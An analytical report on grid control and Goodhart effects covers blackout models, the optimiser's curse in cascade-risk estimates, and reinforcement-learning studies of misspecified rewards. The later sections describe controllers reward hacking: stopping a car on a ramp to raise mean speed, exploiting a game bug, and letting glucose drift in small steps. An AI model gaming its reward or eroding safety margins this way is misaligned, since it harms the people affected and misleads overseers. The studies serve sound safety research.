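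Carreras, Lynch and colleagues used OPA in *Blackout mitigation assessment in power transmission systems* (2003) to study what happens when operators get better at dealing with small problems. They took a standard test network with 118 buses (the nodes where lines, plants and customers connect) and changed one rule so that overloaded lines could not fail until more than 10 were overloaded at once. Dobson and colleagues interpret this as more effective operation that clears small overloads before they do damage, which is what a good controller should achieve.

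Blackouts with few line outages became rarer, as intended. But Dobson and colleagues report that once the simulated grid had settled into its new equilibrium, large blackouts were more frequent than before.

Suppose a grid has 80 small blackouts and 20 large ones over some period under the old rule, and 50 small and 30 large under the new rule. The total falls from 100 to 80, so a controller scored on the number of blackouts would be rated a success, even though large blackouts increased by half.

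Each small blackout had led to stronger lines in the part of the grid where it happened. When the operators prevented these blackouts, those upgrades stopped. Demand kept growing, and the lines ran closer to their limits until more than 10 could overload together.

The harm appears only in the long term, after the grid has readjusted. A utility that tested such a controller for one or two years might therefore see only the benefit. A rise in average line loading could give an earlier warning, if someone was monitoring it and did not mistake it for better use of the network.

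This mechanism can occur even when the controller doesn't trade margin for money. In the town's dispatch, the controller used up the margin itself because doing so raised its score. In OPA, the operators only prevent failures, and the margin disappears because demand grows and nobody builds more capacity. A trained controller could have the same effect if planners took its good record as evidence that the lines were strong enough.

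The harm probably depends on how the owners decide what to upgrade. If they also strengthened lines that had been overloaded without failing, the increase in large blackouts should be smaller, because upgrades would continue even when the operators prevented outages. Dobson and colleagues write that engineers do respond to near misses and simulated blackouts, though less strongly than to real ones. The basic version of OPA leaves out these responses, so it may exaggerate the effect.

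In *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation*, Newman, Carreras and colleagues report that attempts to prevent blackouts increase large ones only in some cases. Blackouts of all sizes may instead become less frequent while the ratio of large to small stays the same.

### The comparison with forest fires

Dobson and colleagues compare the OPA result to fire-fighting. If crews put out every small fire, brush accumulates and trees grow closer together, so a fire that does escape can become enormous. Noël and colleagues use the same comparison for a low μ. They compare a high μ to starting fires on purpose in fire-prone areas, or dropping snow where an avalanche is about to occur.

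The comparison fits the sandpile better than it fits a grid. A small fire burns fuel and a small cascade removes sand, so each makes the next event less dangerous. When power returns after a small blackout, the lines have the same limits as before, and the grid is safer only if someone decides to strengthen it.

Foresters may need some fires to clear the brush, but a grid company can get the benefit of a small blackout without having one if it treats overloads as a reason to add capacity. The comparison with forest fires therefore doesn't justify allowing small blackouts.

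### How well the models match real grids

*Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network* (Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues, 2019) tests OPA against records from the western North American grid, including national blackout reports and one utility's log of 8,864 line outages over ten years. It uses three models of the grid, with 1,553, 2,504 and 19,402 buses.

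They adjusted OPA's settings on the smallest model, running it for 200,000 simulated days, until its blackouts resembled the real ones. The simulated blackouts then matched the real ones in the distribution of power lost, the number of lines out per blackout, and the average propagation λ at successive stages of a cascade. The same settings, rescaled for the number of lines, also worked on the second model but failed badly on the largest.

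The cause was the shape of the network. In the largest model, 56% of the lines belong to tree-like branches, compared with 11% in the smallest. Power has only one route to customers on such a branch, so every failure causes some loss of supply and, in OPA, an upgrade. Carreras and colleagues restored the match by making overloaded lines on the branches ten times less likely to fail. They argue that a reduction makes physical sense, but they chose its size to fit the data.

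The match is good evidence that OPA can reproduce the overall statistics of a real grid's blackouts, but weaker evidence for the result about small outages. Nobody has observed the same grid for decades both with and without a rule that prevents small outages, and a model that fits a grid's history can still be wrong about how that grid would respond to a change.

OPA also leaves out much of the physics. It assumes the same voltage everywhere, so it could not have reproduced the Iberian blackout, which both the official panel and *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems* (2026) attribute mainly to voltage instability. More broadly, *Nodal Braess's Paradox and Inertia Destabilization with Dynamic Node and Line Failures* (2026) criticises physicists for usually treating a cascade as a series of steady states in which lines fail, when real cascades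 also involve fast swings in the whole system and generators that disconnect. Sandpile models are cruder still. Motter and Yang (2017), in *The Unfolding and Control of Network Cascades*, note that a failure in such models can spread only to neighbours, while on a grid it can overload a line far away.

More realistic simulations support part of this picture. A University of Manchester model with 1,000 buses includes voltage collapse and a rough treatment of generator instability. Dobson and colleagues report that it also has a critical loading at which the average blackout size rises sharply and blackout sizes follow a power law with an exponent of −1.5. In *Improving power-grid systems via topological changes*, Ódor, Papp and colleagues (2023) simulated generator swings on models of the European grid with up to 13,420 nodes and found power-law tails near the point where generators begin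 to lose synchrony. Both results suggest that cascades grow sharply as a grid approaches a critical state, but neither study tested whether preventing small outages pushes the grid towards that state.

Researchers disagree about why blackout sizes follow a power law. Carlson and Doyle proposed highly optimised tolerance as an alternative to self-organised criticality. In their theory, engineers place limited protection where they expect it to do the most good, and the failures that remain have power-law sizes. Stubna and Fowler fitted a version to the North American records by assuming that blackouts spread along a line, and the fit improved when they allowed for some misplaced protection. Ódor and colleagues think the theory probably suits failures without cascades better. They also mention the hypothesis that blackout sizes follow a power law because city sizes do. If city sizes are the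 whole explanation, the power law gives no reason to expect that preventing small blackouts will cause more large ones.

Dobson and colleagues say it is an open question how close real grids are to the equilibrium in OPA. They add that running near a critical point is not necessarily bad, since a heavily loaded grid also brings economic gains. The argument about margins mostly does not depend on these points. In the CASCADE model, λ rises as the average margin shrinks, whatever the cause, so a controller that loads lines closer to their limits to save money would raise λ even on a grid that had never organised itself towards an equilibrium.

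The 2026 sandpile papers treat the control problem with more mathematical rigour, but contain little about grids. The two 2026 grid papers address different questions. *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures* simulates how decarbonisation could change the risk of large blackouts in Europe, and notes that sending more power over the transmission network makes overloads and cascades more likely. *Nodal Braess's Paradox* examines how generator trips interact with line failures. A modern version of the 2003 experiment would need to model voltages, generator trips and upgrade decisions like those of real companies. It would also have to simulate decades of operation, because the large blackouts may take years to appear.

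## Errors in the estimated cascade probability

The controller has only an estimate of the cascade probability, from a simulator or a learned model. It chooses an operating point (a particular combination of generation, switching and load) partly because the estimate for that point is low, which makes that estimate less trustworthy than the estimates for other points.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a controller compares 1,000 operating points that all have a true annual cascade probability of 1%. Each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The errors average zero, but the lowest of 1,000 normal draws is typically 3.24 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest estimate is about

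1 − 3.24 × 0.2 = 0.35%

The controller picks the point with the lowest estimated cascade probability and reports 0.35%, but the actual probability is 1%. It would report 0.69% if it had only 10 points to choose from, and 0.03% if it had a million. Faster search therefore makes the reported probability less accurate, even with the same estimator, because the controller can compare more points.

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect and showed that, on average, the chosen option turns out worse than estimated even when every estimate is unbiased. The effect is the simplest form of the regressional variant of Goodhart's law.

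Every point in this example is equally risky, so the harm comes from acting on the false figure, not from the choice of point. At €500 million per cascade, J overstates the value of the chosen point's safety by about €3.2 million a year. Managers who believe the 0.35% figure may also decide that thinner margins are acceptable.

A limit on the estimated probability has the same weakness. Suppose all 1,000 points have a true risk of 1.5%, and the estimate must be 1% or less. Each point has a 0.6% chance of passing by chance, so about six pass and the controller takes the cheapest. That point's estimated risk is within the limit, but its true risk is 50% above it.

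The gap is smaller when the points' true risks differ, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed when they corrected the figures in their paper. If the true risks also vary around 1% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the chosen point has an estimated risk of about 0.08% and a true risk of about 0.54%. The estimate is still far too low, but the search has nearly halved the risk from the 1% average. The gap also shrinks if the estimates share most of their error, because an error common to every point can't affect which one is chosen.

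### Why the errors favour thin margins

Errors are rarely the same size at every level of line loading. Operators have spent decades keeping lines away from their limits, so they have plenty of data on moderate loading but little on loading near the limits, where the estimates are least certain.

Suppose 900 of the points are familiar and have errors of 0.1 percentage points, while 100 are near a limit and have errors of 0.3. All have a true risk of 1%. The lowest estimate among the familiar points is about 0.68%, and the lowest among those near a limit is about 0.25%. The controller will almost certainly choose a point near a limit, although those points are no safer. Even if their true risk were 1.5%, one of them would have the lowest estimate about a quarter of the time. Running near a limit also tends to save money, so these points would have an even greater advantage under J.

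### Errors outside the fitted range

The errors discussed so far are random and average zero at every operating point. A model can also be wrong in a consistent direction once the controller leaves the range in which engineers fitted the model, as in the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. This separate problem can occur even if the controller considers only one new operating point.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example with unlimited, noise-free data. An outcome rises steadily with a setting t until t is just below 1, then drops to zero at t = 1. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin. If the peak is 100 and the drop starts at t = 0.99, the line explains 96% of the variation in the outcome. But the line keeps rising, so an optimiser chooses t = 1, where the line predicts 99.5 and the true value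 is zero. A second analyst with separate data would fit the same line and confirm the wrong prediction.

The data here cover the dangerous region, but the region is so small that a large error there barely affects the average fit. The error would be even harder to detect if the data stopped short of the limit. Bastani and colleagues also simulated the placement of refugees in cities, with outcomes designed so that no placement policy could raise expected employment. Standard methods still estimated gains of around 60%. Of the 55 papers they surveyed that optimised decisions using estimated models, 35 evaluated the decisions with the same model used to choose them.

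Learned grid models can fail in a similar way. *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow* (Jolotia and Pareek, 2026) tested three neural networks that predict a grid's state or its best dispatch much faster than a conventional solver. One of them, GENCO, was trained on loads up to about 1.25 times normal on a 118-bus grid that could carry at least 2.45 times normal. A version tuned to that grid followed the true voltage within the training range, but beyond it the predicted voltage fell much more slowly than the true voltage. At the loading limit, the voltage error was two to three orders of magnitude larger than within the training range. A risk estimate based on those voltages would be too low near the loading limit, where the margin is thinnest.

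Another network, GridSFM, shows how an aggregate can hide such a failure. When Jolotia and Pareek added one heavily loaded short line to a 2,000-bus grid, the settings GridSFM chose pushed nearby generators far past their reactive power limits. The average violation rose from 23% to 482% of the generators' permitted range, while the error in total generation cost stayed at 1.1%. Used on their own, these networks give no error estimate, so the user gets no warning. GridSFM did stay more accurate than a standard simplified calculation up to the loading limit, so the failures aren't universal. None of the three networks predicts cascades, but a cascade estimator built on one would inherit its errors.

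### How engineers estimate rare cascades

The simplest method is Monte Carlo simulation, in which engineers simulate many days with random faults and count the days with a cascade. If the true daily probability is p, the estimate from N days has variance p(1 − p)/N. For a rare event, the relative error is about 1/√(Np), so precision depends on the number of cascades observed rather than the number of days simulated.

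Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2013), in *How Many Occurrences of Rare Blackout Events Are Needed*, calculate that 11 occurrences are enough to estimate the probability of a rare event within a factor of two with 95% confidence. If a cascade has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each day, observing 11 takes about 110,000 simulated days, or 300 years.

Suppose a controller has to tell an operating point with a daily probability of 1 in 10,000 from one with 2 in 10,000. After N days at each, the expected counts differ by 0.0001N, and the standard deviation of the difference is √(0.0003N). For the gap to equal two standard deviations,

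0.0001N = 2√(0.0003N), so N = 120,000 days for each point

The expected counts are then 12 and 24 cascades. A test that requires a gap of two standard deviations would still miss the difference about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 235,000 days for each point.

Even 120,000 simulated days per point are not enough for a search over 1,000 points. Suppose every point has a cascade risk of 1 in 5,000 per day. The point with the fewest simulated cascades will show only about ten, fewer than the 12 expected from a point that really is twice as safe. With only 10,000 days each, about 135 of the 1,000 points would show no cascades.

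Importance sampling needs fewer runs because engineers make failures artificially common, then give each simulated cascade a smaller weight to compensate. If they multiply every component's failure probability by 1.5, a cascade of ten such failures becomes about 58 times as likely, so each one counts as roughly 1/58 of a cascade. If that weight were typical, the 120,000 days would fall to about 2,100.

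Guo, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Towards High-Efficiency Cascading Outage Simulation and Analysis in Power Systems*, tested importance sampling on a 300-bus grid with a simplified version of the OPA model. They found no blackout larger than 1,000 MW in 50,000 ordinary runs. With importance sampling, they found blackouts of up to 1,400 MW in only 2,000 runs, including some with probabilities near 1 in 100 million. A larger multiplier revealed rarer events but made the estimates for common ones noisier. A related method, importance splitting, divides the path to failure into stages. *Short-Term Reliability Evaluation of Generating Systems Using Fixed-Effort Generalized Splitting* (2020) estimates the chance of reaching each stage from the one before, then multiplies these chances. For example, four stages with a 10% chance each give an overall probability of 1 in 10,000, and each 10% chance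 is easy to estimate.

These methods can make an estimate very precise without making the underlying model more accurate. In *Importance sampling the union of rare events*, Owen, Maximov and Chertkov (2017) estimated grid failure probabilities below 10⁻²² with a relative error of about 0.24%, using 10,000 samples. They assumed that the phase differences between connected parts of the grid follow a joint normal distribution. If the real distribution has slightly heavier tails, the true probability could be many orders of magnitude higher, and no grid will run long enough for anyone to check the estimate against observed failures.

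Learned predictors are faster still, which matters for a controller that acts every few minutes. Biswas and Naeini (2026), in *Foundation Models Meet Power Grid Topology for Cascade Prediction*, simulated 30,000 cascades on each of two test grids. They combined a graph neural network with a language model to predict each cascade's final size class from its first four steps. The F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect predictor, was 0.94 on one grid and 0.92 on the other. When they trained on the smaller grid and tested on the larger, accuracy was 0.72, and a small amount of calibration raised it to 0.83.

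This system predicts how large a cascade will become once two lines have failed, not whether a cascade will start. Its training data come from a simulator in which only line overloads spread failures, so it can't learn about voltage collapse. Good test scores are also less informative when events are rare. If the daily probability of a cascade were 1 in 10,000, a classifier that raised a false alarm on 0.4% of safe days would produce about 40 false alarms for every real cascade.

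### When further optimisation helps, is useless or does harm

In the examples where every point had normal errors of the same size, searching harder made the report less accurate but did not make the chosen point worse than average. With other kinds of error it can. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as

M = G + ξ

where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. For a grid, G would be safety, M the estimated safety and a positive ξ an overestimate. They represent optimisation as keeping only the candidates with the highest M and ask what happens to G as the cut-off rises. In most of their results, ξ is independent of G.

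The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The table compares two candidates, one with the best possible goal value, 1, and one with the worst, 0. It shows how many times more likely the better candidate is to pass a cut-off on M. The normal error has a standard deviation of 1, the exponential error has a mean of 1, and the power-law density falls as ξ^−3.5.

| Distribution of the error | Cut-off of 2 | Cut-off of 5 |
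|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.0 | 110 |
| Exponential | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law | 5.7 | 1.7 |

With normal errors, raising the cut-off increasingly favours the better candidate, because the worse one needs a far less likely error to pass. With exponential errors, the advantage stays constant, so further optimisation doesn't help. With power-law errors, the advantage shrinks towards 1, because a candidate that passes a very high cut-off almost always does so through a huge error, whatever its goal value. Stricter selection then loses the earlier gains, and the expected goal value falls back to the average for an unselected candidate. If the goal value has a heavier tail than the error, optimisation keeps helping.

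El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the useless case weak Goodhart and the harmful case strong Goodhart. They suggest that when the goal is bounded and the error is heavy-tailed, selecting more narrowly than the top 14% of candidates can become counterproductive, even if M and G have a correlation of 0.99. By the same rule, safely choosing the best of 1,000 candidates would require a correlation of about 0.9999995.

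*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal and defines three forms of the law by what happens to the goal in the limit.

| Form | Expected goal under ever stronger optimisation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Rises to its maximum, though M tells the best candidates apart less and less well | Normal goal, independent normal error |
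| Weak | Stays below its maximum | Goal between 0 and 1, exponential error |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Exponential goal, with heavy-tailed errors that are largest where the goal is low |

The labels differ slightly between the papers. A bounded goal with an independent power-law error is labelled strong in the 2024 paper because the goal declines, but weak under the 2025 definitions because the goal declines only to its average.

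For a normal goal and error with variances a and b and covariance c, Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the expected goal above a high cut-off m is about

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees that a + c is positive. Without that assumption, normally distributed errors can also do harm. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the factor is −0.25, so the goal gets worse as the cut-off rises. A negative c means the measure tends to overrate the worst candidates.

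### Which form fits a cascade estimator

Sampling noise alone probably does little harm. The error in the cascade count comes from independent random draws and is roughly normal once a simulation has produced a few dozen cascades. An estimated probability also can't fall below zero, so it can't understate a point's risk by more than the risk itself.

But this bound also means that the model can greatly understate the risk only at a dangerous point. Suppose 990 points have a true risk of 1% and the usual errors of 0.2 percentage points. At the other ten, the true risk is 10%, but the model reports 0.1% because it omits voltage collapse. A random choice would carry an average risk of 1.09%. The controller picks the point with the lowest estimate, so it will almost always choose one of the ten with a true risk of 10%.

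This resembles the strong form, which seems most plausible for a controller that can reach operating points with mechanisms its model omits. A controller confined to familiar points might well stay in the benign case. The theorems don't settle which case applies, because they describe scores that keep rising, whereas an estimated risk can't fall below zero. None of these papers measures the errors of a cascade estimator.

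The errors can cause trouble without being heavy-tailed if their size depends on the true value, as it probably does on a grid. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved similar results about tails in *Catastrophic Goodhart* and gave a counterexample in which mediocre candidates have normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and all other candidates have no error. The highest scores then come from lucky mediocre candidates, and in the limit the gain from optimising disappears.

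In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can know the tail of the error distribution in advance, so nobody can locate the point where optimisation starts to do harm. Their argument concerns general-purpose AI, whose true goal nobody can write down. On a grid, engineers can measure part of the error by using a more detailed simulator to rerun the operating points the controller selects, but this doesn't measure the difference between that simulator and the real grid.

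### What Bayesian shrinkage and more data correct

A statistician might reply that the optimiser's curse has a well-known cure. Smith and Winkler's own paper uses hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes. The method pulls each estimate towards a prior average, and pulls harder when the estimate is noisy:

corrected estimate = prior mean + s² / (s² + e²) × (estimate − prior mean)

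Here s is the standard deviation of the true risks and e is the standard deviation of the errors. When both were 0.2 percentage points, the estimated risk at the chosen point was 0.08%. The formula corrects this to 0.54%, which is the average true risk at that point.

If every estimate is equally noisy, shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged, so the controller chooses the same point but reports its cascade probability accurately. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, treats accurate reporting and better choice as separate aims that need different corrections. When the noise is unequal, shrinkage can also improve the choice. For the 900 familiar points and 100 points near a limit, again with s at 0.2, it raises the lowest familiar estimate from 0.68% to 0.74% and the lowest estimate near a limit from 0.25% to 0.77%, so the controller now chooses the familiar point.

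The Bayesian correction works only if the prior is right. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that such corrections are sensitive to the prior, arguably more so after selection. Suppose the points near a limit have an average risk of 3%, but engineers use a prior mean of 1% from ordinary operation. An estimate of 2.5% for one of those points then shrinks to about 1.5%, so the correction hides a real danger. A separate prior for points near the limit would help, but operators lack the data to set it.

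Running four times as many simulations halves the random error and raises the lowest of the 1,000 estimates from 0.35% to about 0.68%. Rerunning only the chosen point with fresh random draws takes less computation and gives an unbiased estimate of that point's risk within the simulator. Neither step fixes a simulator that omits a mechanism or uses a wrong line rating.

Real data could correct such errors, but the data accumulate slowly, and few come from the conditions where the estimates most need correcting. As Dobson (2007) explains, engineers have already designed grids to withstand the failures they anticipate, but a huge number of rare, unanticipated ones remain. Bell (2020), in *Elicitation of Structured Expert Judgement*, considers it extremely difficult to model the probability of a regional or system-wide shutdown, partly because each event follows a different path, and uses structured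 expert judgement instead. Experts can allow for mechanisms that a simulator omits, but they can't rank thousands of operating points every five minutes.

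## What trained controllers have done with misspecified rewards

The argument that local safety margins erode has so far rested mostly on theorems, fixed rules and worked examples. Researchers have also trained controllers on deliberately wrong rewards to see how the controllers behave. They use reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The controller trains on the wrong reward, called the proxy reward, and the researchers judge the result by a separate true reward not used in training.

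### Nine proxy rewards in four simulated tasks

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine proxy rewards for four tasks. In the traffic task, the controller sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In the epidemic task, it raises, lowers or maintains the level of COVID-19 restrictions each day in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the glucose task, it decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth task is the Atari game Riverraid, in which it flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies.

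Pan and colleagues tested whether more capable controllers do more harm when the reward is wrong. They measured capability mainly by the size of the controller's neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. The table shows how the true reward changed as the networks grew.

| Task | What is wrong with the proxy | Kind of error | Did true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
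| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Uses mean velocity instead of commute time | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures velocity only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | Penalises harm to health too little | Weights | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
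| Riverraid | Penalises jerky movement too little | Weights | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Concept | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Concept | Yes, gradually |

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of those cases it fell suddenly, because networks above a certain size behaved differently from smaller ones. Pan and colleagues call these shifts phase transitions. A trial with a slightly smaller network may give no warning of them. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad controllers automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted one, but each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

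### The car that never merged

In one of the traffic simulations, cars join a highway from a ramp. The designers want short commutes but reward mean velocity, a seemingly close proxy. Controllers with small networks let the self-driving car merge, which slightly slows the cars already on the highway. Controllers with large networks stop the car on the ramp. Mean velocity rises because the highway cars, which greatly outnumber those on the ramp, no longer have to make room. But the average commute gets longer because the passengers in the stopped car never arrive.

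The mean speed of traffic can rise even when one car stops. In a hypothetical example, 19 cars drive at 20 metres per second while one merges at 15, so the mean is 19.75. If the merging car stops and the others speed up to 22, the mean rises to 20.9.

The mean hides the stopped car, just as mean loading hid the line at 98 MW. But the stopped car harms its passengers at once and is visible to anyone watching the simulation, whereas a line with no margin harms nobody until something else fails. The experiment therefore confirms that a trained controller will sacrifice one part of a system for a better average, but it doesn't show how long a less visible sacrifice would go unnoticed.

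More precise control and better information did not help. When Pan and colleagues let a traffic controller set its acceleration more precisely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. More testing in the epidemic simulation gave the controller better information but similarly lowered the true reward, though only slightly.

### The proxies that did no harm

Four of the nine proxies included everything the designers cared about but gave one aim too little weight. Only one of these weighting errors lowered true reward as the networks grew, compared with four of the five errors of concept or scope. Nine hand-picked proxies are too few to establish a rate, but the pattern makes sense. Even a small penalty gives the controller some reason to hold back, and if the penalty steepens as conditions worsen, it can stop the controller well before the extreme. One version of J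 kept 5.5 MW of margin on the town's line for this reason.

The fourth harmless proxy rewarded the Riverraid controller for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. Larger networks shot less but steered better, so they survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. Better steering raised both the proxy and the true reward. A similar overlap can protect safety margins, since a metric that counts line losses can keep lines lightly loaded.

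These harmless results have exceptions. Some of the Riverraid controllers found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game ran on, which earned them a high proxy reward. A separate test used a weak penalty on jerky movement, apparently the same proxy that was harmless in the table. Longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, so a proxy that is safe with one kind of extra capability may not be safe with another.

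One of the five harmful cases is also less alarming than that label suggests. In the glucose task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the extra insulin saves money only if preventing one visit takes fewer than about 4,200 units, and it took more. The controller therefore spent more on safety than the true reward justified, which is the opposite of eroding a safety margin.

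Pan and colleagues tested whether the correlation between the proxy and true rewards could distinguish harmful proxies from harmless ones. The most highly correlated proxies caused no harm, and negatively correlated ones caused the most. But some proxies did harm despite a clearly positive correlation, so a positive correlation measured before training doesn't prove that a proxy is safe.

### Which kind of error an omitted margin is

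Pan and colleagues say a reward has an ontological error when it uses different quantities from the true reward to express the same aim. They classify the epidemic reward that ignores political cost this way, so a score with no term for a line's safety margin has an ontological error too.

In the epidemic case, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which improved the proxy score by keeping both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But restrictions were also high at times when the public could see few signs of illness, which might cause unrest, and the proxy did not count that. The controller raised its score by worsening the quantity that the reward left out, as the theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell predicts.

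A grid score could also contain the other two errors. Its weights are wrong if it credits margin at €29 a megawatt when the public would value it at €40. Its scope is wrong if it counts only the components on its list of monitored equipment. A score at Ernestinovo would have had this second error, because the automatic checks there left out the coupler. Pan and colleagues' example of a scope error is a city that monitors speeds only on highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. Engineers can correct a weight by changing one number, but adding a missing component may require new sensors.

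### Proxies that correlate until someone optimises them

Designers usually pick a proxy because it tracks what they want in the behaviour they are used to seeing. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines this relative to a base policy (a policy is the rule a controller uses to choose its actions). A reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a controller optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

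On the highway, the base policy is a standard model of human driving, under which higher speeds correlate with shorter commutes. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation doesn't show what happens when a car does. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation for the same proxy over runs of controllers in training and found it was negative, so the figure depends heavily on whose behaviour the designer samples. For a grid, the natural base policy is the operators' past practice, which leaves out the operating points they avoided.

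Laidlaw and colleagues trained controllers on versions of three of Pan's tasks. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and figures closer to zero are better.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy optimised freely | Proxy with the best penalty | True reward optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
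| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Free optimisation of the proxy made traffic about 25 times worse than human-like driving. The penalty in the fourth column makes the controller pay for straying from the base policy. It works because of a bound that Laidlaw and colleagues prove:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the reward under that policy, and r is the correlation. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the controller's mix of situations and actions differs from the base policy's. It grows quickly when the controller spends time where the base policy rarely went. If r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, the square-root term is 0.6, so a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. If χ² is 9 instead, the square-root term is 1.8, and the same proxy gain no longer guarantees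 any true gain.

The glucose task shows why the penalty has to apply to situations as well as actions. Laidlaw and colleagues reversed the two rewards, so that the true reward is for the patient's health and the proxy gives weight to the cost of insulin. A controller can then give slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, so that each action looks almost normal but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Penalising only unusual actions left the true reward at about −73,000, no better than the base policy.

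This experiment resembles margin erosion more closely than the others do. A healthy glucose range is a limit on one local quantity, and the controller crosses it in steps too small to look unusual. A grid controller that trims a line's margin by 0.1 MW every five minutes would behave in much the same way.

The figures for the best penalty somewhat overstate what a real designer could achieve, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose its form and strength using the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have. The penalty also limits good changes, not just bad ones. The controllers achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only about 21% in the epidemic task.

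### Repairing a reward from comparisons

Designers can also correct a proxy reward after seeing the behavior it produces. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) keep the designers' reward and add a correction to it. They train a controller on the current reward, then ask a judge to compare its runs with those of a reference policy, choosing the better run in each pair. They train a neural network to learn a correction that fits these choices, then repeat the process with the corrected reward.

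Comparisons alone don't determine the correction, since the network could fit an answer by either raising the reward of the better run or lowering the reward of the worse one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour lowering it because they think most harmful proxies give too much credit to some bad behaviour. They also discourage any correction where the proxy already ranked the two runs correctly. On the highway, this should reduce the reward for blocking the ramp and change little else.

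They tested the method on the traffic, epidemic and glucose tasks and on a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. They scaled the true reward so that the reference policy scored 0 and a controller trained on the true reward scored 1. Averaged over three training runs, the repaired rewards produced controllers that scored above 0 in all four tasks. In every task except traffic, the method beat each of five alternatives by a statistically significant amount in at least one round of repair. In traffic, after two rounds, it only matched a method that learns the whole reward from comparisons.

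Longer training on the repaired reward gave equal or better results in the traffic and epidemic tasks. In the glucose task, performance eventually got worse because the repaired reward was still a proxy, and with further optimisation the controller exploited flaws that the repair had not fixed.

In these experiments, a simulated judge compared the two runs using the true reward, with some random error. A human judge would have to notice the harm. That is easy with a car stuck on a ramp, but two uneventful days on a grid look alike even if one left a line with 2 MW of margin and the other left it with 30 MW. Reward repair could protect margins only if the judge saw them in the record of each run and knew how much they mattered.

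### Controllers trained to stop cascades

Several recent controllers are trained directly on cascades. The controller in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation* (Meng, Xu and Zhu, 2025) adjusts each power station's output as successive shocks hit the grid. Those in *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) and *Adaptive Line Switching for Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems* (Sami, Biswas and Naeini, 2026) disconnect selected lines so that power takes other routes and the cascade stops sooner. All three papers used small standard test grids, the largest with 118 buses.

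| Controller | What the reward contains | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Generation cost, lost load, a bonus if the power-flow calculation works for at least half of the remaining pieces of the grid, a bonus for surviving all the shocks | Survived 95.5% of trials on the 14-bus grid and 97.8% on the 118-bus grid |
| Zhou and colleagues | Number of stages in the cascade, new line outages, share of load lost, a small cost for acting, a large penalty if the calculation fails | Clearly fewer stages and outages, slightly less lost load |
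| Sami and colleagues | Lost load, line outages, deliberate switching, changes in the number of overloaded lines, a bonus when the cascade stops | Cascades 14.5% to 20.5% smaller, lost load 4.8% to 27.8% lower |

All three controllers observe each line's load relative to its limit. But none of the rewards includes the distance to that limit, and none of the papers reports the margins that the controller leaves. If cost and lost load are equal, a controller receives the same immediate reward whether the surviving lines all run at 99% of their limits or at 50%.

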